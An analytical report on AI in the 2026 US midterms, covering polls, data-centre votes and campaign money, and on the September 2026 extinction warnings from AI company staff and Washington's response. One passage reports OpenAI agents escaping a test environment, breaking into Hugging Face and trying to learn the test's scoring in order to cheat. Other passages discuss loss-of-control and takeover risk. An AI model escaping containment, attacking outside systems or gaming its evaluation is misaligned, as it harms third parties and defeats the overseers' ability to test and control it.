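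Polls give mixed evidence on how much AI mattered to voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. But in a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, AI ranked last among the options for what drove people's votes, at 1%. Brent Buchanan, who runs Cygnal, gave this figure at a webinar that Mills covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

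Both results could be right if CBS let voters rate data centres separately and Cygnal made them choose between issues. A voter can sincerely call data centres a major factor and still vote on the cost of living. Cygnal's respondents gave the issue low priority but weren't indifferent to it, since they placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on.

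CBS News adds that most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but this doesn't show that the opposition benefited Democrats, as CBS concludes. If 70 of 100 voters oppose a local data centre, 52 of the 100 vote Democratic, and the two are unrelated, then about 36 of the 70 opponents will vote Democratic. That is a majority, even though data centres haven't changed any votes. Most Republicans in the exit poll also opposed a data centre in their area, and they still voted predominantly Republican.

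The economy and Donald Trump explain the national result better than AI does. Another exit-poll report (CBS News, 2026) found that people who called the economy bad voted for Democrats, and that most voters disapproved of Trump's tariffs and of the military action against Iran. According to Mills, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres before the election. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. AI may still have decided some close races, but testing this would require comparing Democrats who campaigned on it with similar Democrats who didn't.

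### Data centres, bills and jobs

Voters had a more direct say on data centres in 41 local ballot measures, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped build them. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, points out in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) that 21 of the restrictions that passed were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. Places that hold such a vote are also likely to have organised opponents already.

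Still, opposition to AI data centers is common nationwide. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed having one locally, and 48% were strongly opposed.

Their stated reasons have little to do with extinction. Mills lists electricity bills, water and the environment, and Buchanan heard people in focus groups call the buildings "soulless" and wonder whether the buildings would expand surveillance. CBS News found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good are more opposed to them, so general unease about AI probably contributes. But a town's moratorium is poor evidence that its residents fear losing control of AI. It might also just move the building elsewhere.

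Losing jobs to technology is a separate worry. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who fear technology could make their job obsolete rose by seven points in a year to 27%. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the webinar that young union members in Michigan worried about spending years learning a skill that AI would replace. He thought voters were angry less about any one effect of AI than about a world that felt "less and less in their control". His account is some evidence against the idea that powerlessness makes people indifferent, though he was talking about the economy.

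Extinction did come up in the campaign. In his victory speech, the Georgia senator Jon Ossoff said that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their own AI risks human extinction. He used the tech leaders' warning to attack them, which works on voters who distrust AI companies, whether or not those voters expect AI to kill them.

### Campaign money

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on the midterms to influence AI policy. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which wants stricter regulation and has money from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, spent over $63 million. Ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and has money from the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won.

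The second record looks better only because the network backed many candidates who had safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) found that, for AI and cryptocurrency groups combined, most of the money spent in competitive races went to losing candidates.

Little of the AI money went to such races. Sledge (2026) analysed election filings for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), he found that contested general-election races got only 5% of the direct spending, while the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York. Bores lost his primary in June, although by NDTV Profit's figures Public First spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future only $8 million against him.

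The spending did not produce a clear verdict from voters for either side, but it did have political effects. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees objected to the campaign against Bores. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Politicians who expect voters to punish them for being friendly to the industry may support regulation even if AI changed few votes this time.

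The regulation they support may not be about extinction. Valerie Foushee, one of the main recipients of Public First's money, promised rules for chatbots and technical standards for generative AI. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed SB 1047, also won a House seat with Public First's help and could propose a similar federal law. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election that such a law would need 60 votes in the Senate.

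## The warnings from AI company staff in September 2026

In September 2026, current and former staff of Anthropic and OpenAI wrote publicly that AI could kill everyone, and Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down. These warnings got far more attention than similar ones had before. Two months later, Jon Ossoff used them against "tech titans" in his victory speech. But by early December, they had not led to any binding limit on how fast American companies develop AI.

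### From the July break-in to Amodei's essay

In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a closed environment during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research later investigated at OpenAI's invitation. SMARTmania reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them so they could cheat.

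On 28 July, employees of competing AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the signatory list that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It had 1,134 named or anonymous entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed.

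The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The L.A. Times therefore overstated the request when it wrote that the signatories had urged the government to coordinate a global slowdown.

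On 6 September, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Two days later, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

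Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He later said he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. The figure is one senior researcher's judgement about systems that don't exist yet. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* wrongly attributed the figure to Coxon and gave it as his reason for leaving.

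Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee on 9 September, according to Axios. He wrote that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if anyone builds it without better alignment, and that most people could then die. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In 2023 he put the probability of AI takeover at 22%. His new statement gives no probability, so it doesn't show whether his estimate has risen.

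On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out:

1. Every leading company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
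3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also welcomed the essay. Amodei was asking for a slowdown, not a halt, and hoped it might allow "an extra year or two" for work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

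### What the July break-in changed

Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents behaving the same way could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, also cited break-ins by models from several developers. Coxon thought such incidents made it easier for American companies to agree to slow down, according to The Washington Times (2026).

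These people had worried about AI for years, and in 2025 Amodei had put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. The break-in seems to have changed their views on how soon the danger could arrive and how fast it is safe to go, more than on whether the danger exists. The idea of pacing also predated the break-in. In June, Anthropic had argued in published research that the world lacked the tools to slow AI that speeds up its own development, and the employees made the same point in their letter a month later.

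It is much less clear whether the break-in changed public opinion, because the changes in the polls that repeated a question over the summer were too small to distinguish from chance.

### Why these warnings spread

*The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reports that Coxon's first post had 169 million views within a week, though one person can account for many views. Little of what he and Hubinger said was new. Geoffrey Hinton had estimated a 10 to 20% chance of extinction, and Musk had put it as high as 20%. People had also resigned with warnings before. *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door* (CNN Business, 2026) reports that the former head of Anthropic's safeguards research team left in February 2026, saying that the world was "in peril".

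Commentators offered several explanations for the attention the warnings received. Axios thought that Hubinger's support made Coxon's post far more explosive. It also argued that people inside an AI company may use "a 10% risk" as shorthand for great uncertainty, but that outsiders heard it as an alarm. Others attributed the attention to a publicity campaign.

The employees' earlier letter appeared within weeks of the break-in and was signed by a group of people more senior than Coxon, so a real incident and eminent names were not enough to alarm the public. But the letter asked for "technical and governance tools", a phrase unlikely to frighten readers. In September, Coxon wrote plainly that his employer was risking everyone's lives. The man in charge of the problem at the company then confirmed the accusation and gave a number, when readers would have expected the company to deny it.

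The timing probably also helped the post spread. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, on 3 September. On the day Coxon resigned, the company announced that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. People who had just read this would have found superhuman AI easier to imagine. Still, this is a single case, luck matters a great deal on social networks, and nobody can check how far the post would have spread without Hubinger or the proof.

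The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". He must have been counting only Coxon's time at Anthropic, because Coxon had worked on the same kind of research for three years. Bremmer's doubt also doesn't apply to Hubinger or Christiano.

### The objection that the warnings are marketing

One suspicion is that AI companies call their products dangerous to make them sound powerful and attract customers and investors. Another is that the biggest companies want regulation that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public when Hubinger posted, and Axios reports that many people took his post for either a terrible gaffe or deliberate "fear marketing".

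The resignations are hard to reconcile with the theory that such warnings are marketing. Coxon resigned and urged researchers at other companies to think about what their work was leading to. Joe Benton, who had worked on an Anthropic safety team, published his reasons for leaving three days later and said he wanted to hold AI companies accountable. Neither was helping his former employer recruit. Coxon also wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives tend to play down their fears to the press (Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026)). If he is right, executives are doing the opposite of what a publicity campaign would require.

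The first list of signatories to the employees' letter had 1,134 people, 267 of whom signed anonymously, which is a poor way to seek publicity. Hubinger's message was also an odd advertisement. A company might boast about how powerful its product is, but Hubinger said his company didn't know how to make its future product safe.

It is harder to judge what the companies gave up. OpenAI paused training of Astra for a little more than two weeks, and both companies paused some training while they investigated incidents. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model it describes as significantly more powerful than Astra. Amodei says Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a lead of several months. Some delays were involuntary. Anthropic suspended two other models for several weeks in the summer to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay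 the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials reviewed its capabilities.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) points out another sacrifice, which is that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety.

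Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the best case against taking this at face value:

- Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to start.
- The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where it counted as a risk for investors.
- The products that earn money now came out anyway, including two new models ten days before the shares began trading.

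The blog's author nevertheless believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the prospectus better evidence of the delay than Amodei's essay. The delay may also have cost little. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the essay.

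METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At double speed, a company that made no progress for six weeks would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did before (2 × 46/52 ≈ 1.77). The delay is restraint by the industry's standards, but it leaves Anthropic moving much faster than it did in 2025.

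The suspicion about regulation has more substance. Amodei wants the government to let AI companies coordinate without breaking competition law and to tighten limits on chips for China, both of which would help Anthropic commercially. But he also wants mandatory testing, and a ban on training or releasing models that pass certain thresholds without better safeguards, which would cost Anthropic money. OpenAI's conduct doesn't fit the theory well either. New York legislator Alex Bores says OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat bills in several states that would require outside audits (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). A company hoping to shut out small rivals with costly rules would have welcomed those bills. Bores's explanation is that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite.

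All this is good evidence that the people giving the warnings believe them, though they could be sincere and still be wrong about extinction. It is also fairly good evidence that their companies will act on the warnings only when they don't have to give up too much. Zvi, writing from the safety side, reaches a similar verdict in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate".

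### Palisade Research's interviews

After Coxon's resignation, the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called a ridiculously high number.

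The interviewers asked why people who believe this stay in their jobs. Nanda answered that he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish, the only interviewee from Anthropic, had left because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Irving told Reuters that the companies could stop on their own, and that they exaggerate how much stopping depends on coordinating with rivals.

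Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind said that viewers should certainly distrust her because the company pays her (Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*). Admitting this doesn't remove her conflict of interest, but it is hard to see how it would help the company's marketing.

Palisade admits that the sample is unrepresentative. It approached people through its own contacts, most who accepted had something they wanted to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Coxon. So the series can't show what share of AI company staff expect a catastrophe. It is more useful for showing that those who do expect one disagree about what to do, and how they justify their work.

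### Sceptical researchers

The week's coverage also included sceptics. In the article that Scripps News carried, CNN asked how software could physically kill 8.3 billion people. Khlaaf objected that nobody could test the claim, and other researchers argued against specific extinction scenarios.

Eric Xing, a professor with a doctorate in microbiology, responded to the idea that an AI might design a virus to kill everyone by comparing building one to assembling Lego without instructions. He said that the sequence, temperature, order and surroundings all have to be right, and that one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. He argued that if this were easy, drug design would be easy too.

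Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that an AI wouldn't have to do the laboratory work itself. People already ask AI systems which experiments to run, he said, so a much cleverer system could trick someone into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares suggested that it might use an automated laboratory instead.

Larsen's answer addresses an AI's lack of hands but not the difficulty of the biology. A deceived scientist would face the same failed experiments as an honest one, and she or her colleagues might notice what they were making. Xing's comparison shows how hard the task is for people and present-day tools, but not how hard it would be for a system far better at biology than he is. Hubinger says he fears only that kind of system, so he and Xing could agree entirely about the models of 2026.

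To support her point that nuclear facilities are cut off from the internet, Khlaaf noted that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, had to get in on a USB drive. The example shows that an attacker needs physical access, but also that a person can provide it, perhaps unknowingly, which is the weakness Larsen had in mind.

Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, accepts that AI makes some existential threats worse, including nuclear war. But he thinks the material danger still lies in the weapons, and that very few people in AI know anything about them. He suspects that the thrill of bringing a machine to life leads programmers to expect limitless progress. That may be true of some of them, but it is a guess about motives and would explain excessive hope just as well as excessive fear.

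### The response in Washington

The Trump administration rejected a slowdown. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause", arguing that China wouldn't. President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back because he regards AI as vital for competing with other countries and for the stock market.

Later in September, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, and it does not rule out regulation. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that Trump has described his approach as "self-policing". A company that broke its promises would therefore risk embarrassment but would not be fined.

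Congress produced bills but passed no law. By mid-September the Republican senator John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill requiring a "kill switch" for AI, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none of them had a date for a vote. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections was almost gone.

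The Democrats' victory in November improved the prospects for AI safety legislation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a new AI safety caucus in the House with more than two dozen members from both parties. It also reports that the Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require more incident reporting, and to require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

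On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They wanted shared standards so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind. The next day Amazon unveiled a large open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run. On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" (Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*).

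| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord on audits | Signed by Trump and six companies | No |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI | No |
| Six-week training delay and 14-day wait | Announced by Anthropic | No |
| Federal bills on kill switches, safety standards and superintelligence | None passed | No |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September | Yes, but they only organise the auditing of AI |
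| US rule on Chinese access to chips through foreign data centres | Issued in November | Yes, but it restricts Chinese developers |

The September warnings contributed little to either of the binding measures. California's governor signed the two bills the week Coxon resigned, so legislators had already written and passed them. The chip rule closed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad, and it came out during a scandal over Nvidia's sales to China. Anthropic's delay is more closely connected to the warnings, because Amodei presented it as part of the plan he had begun in September. The delay also departs slightly from the company's argument in February that it makes no sense to pause alone while competitors continue.

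From January, Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that they match their proposals to the framework the White House published in March, which covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. A bill limited to those subjects would have the best chance of becoming law, but it would not help prevent people from losing control of an AI.
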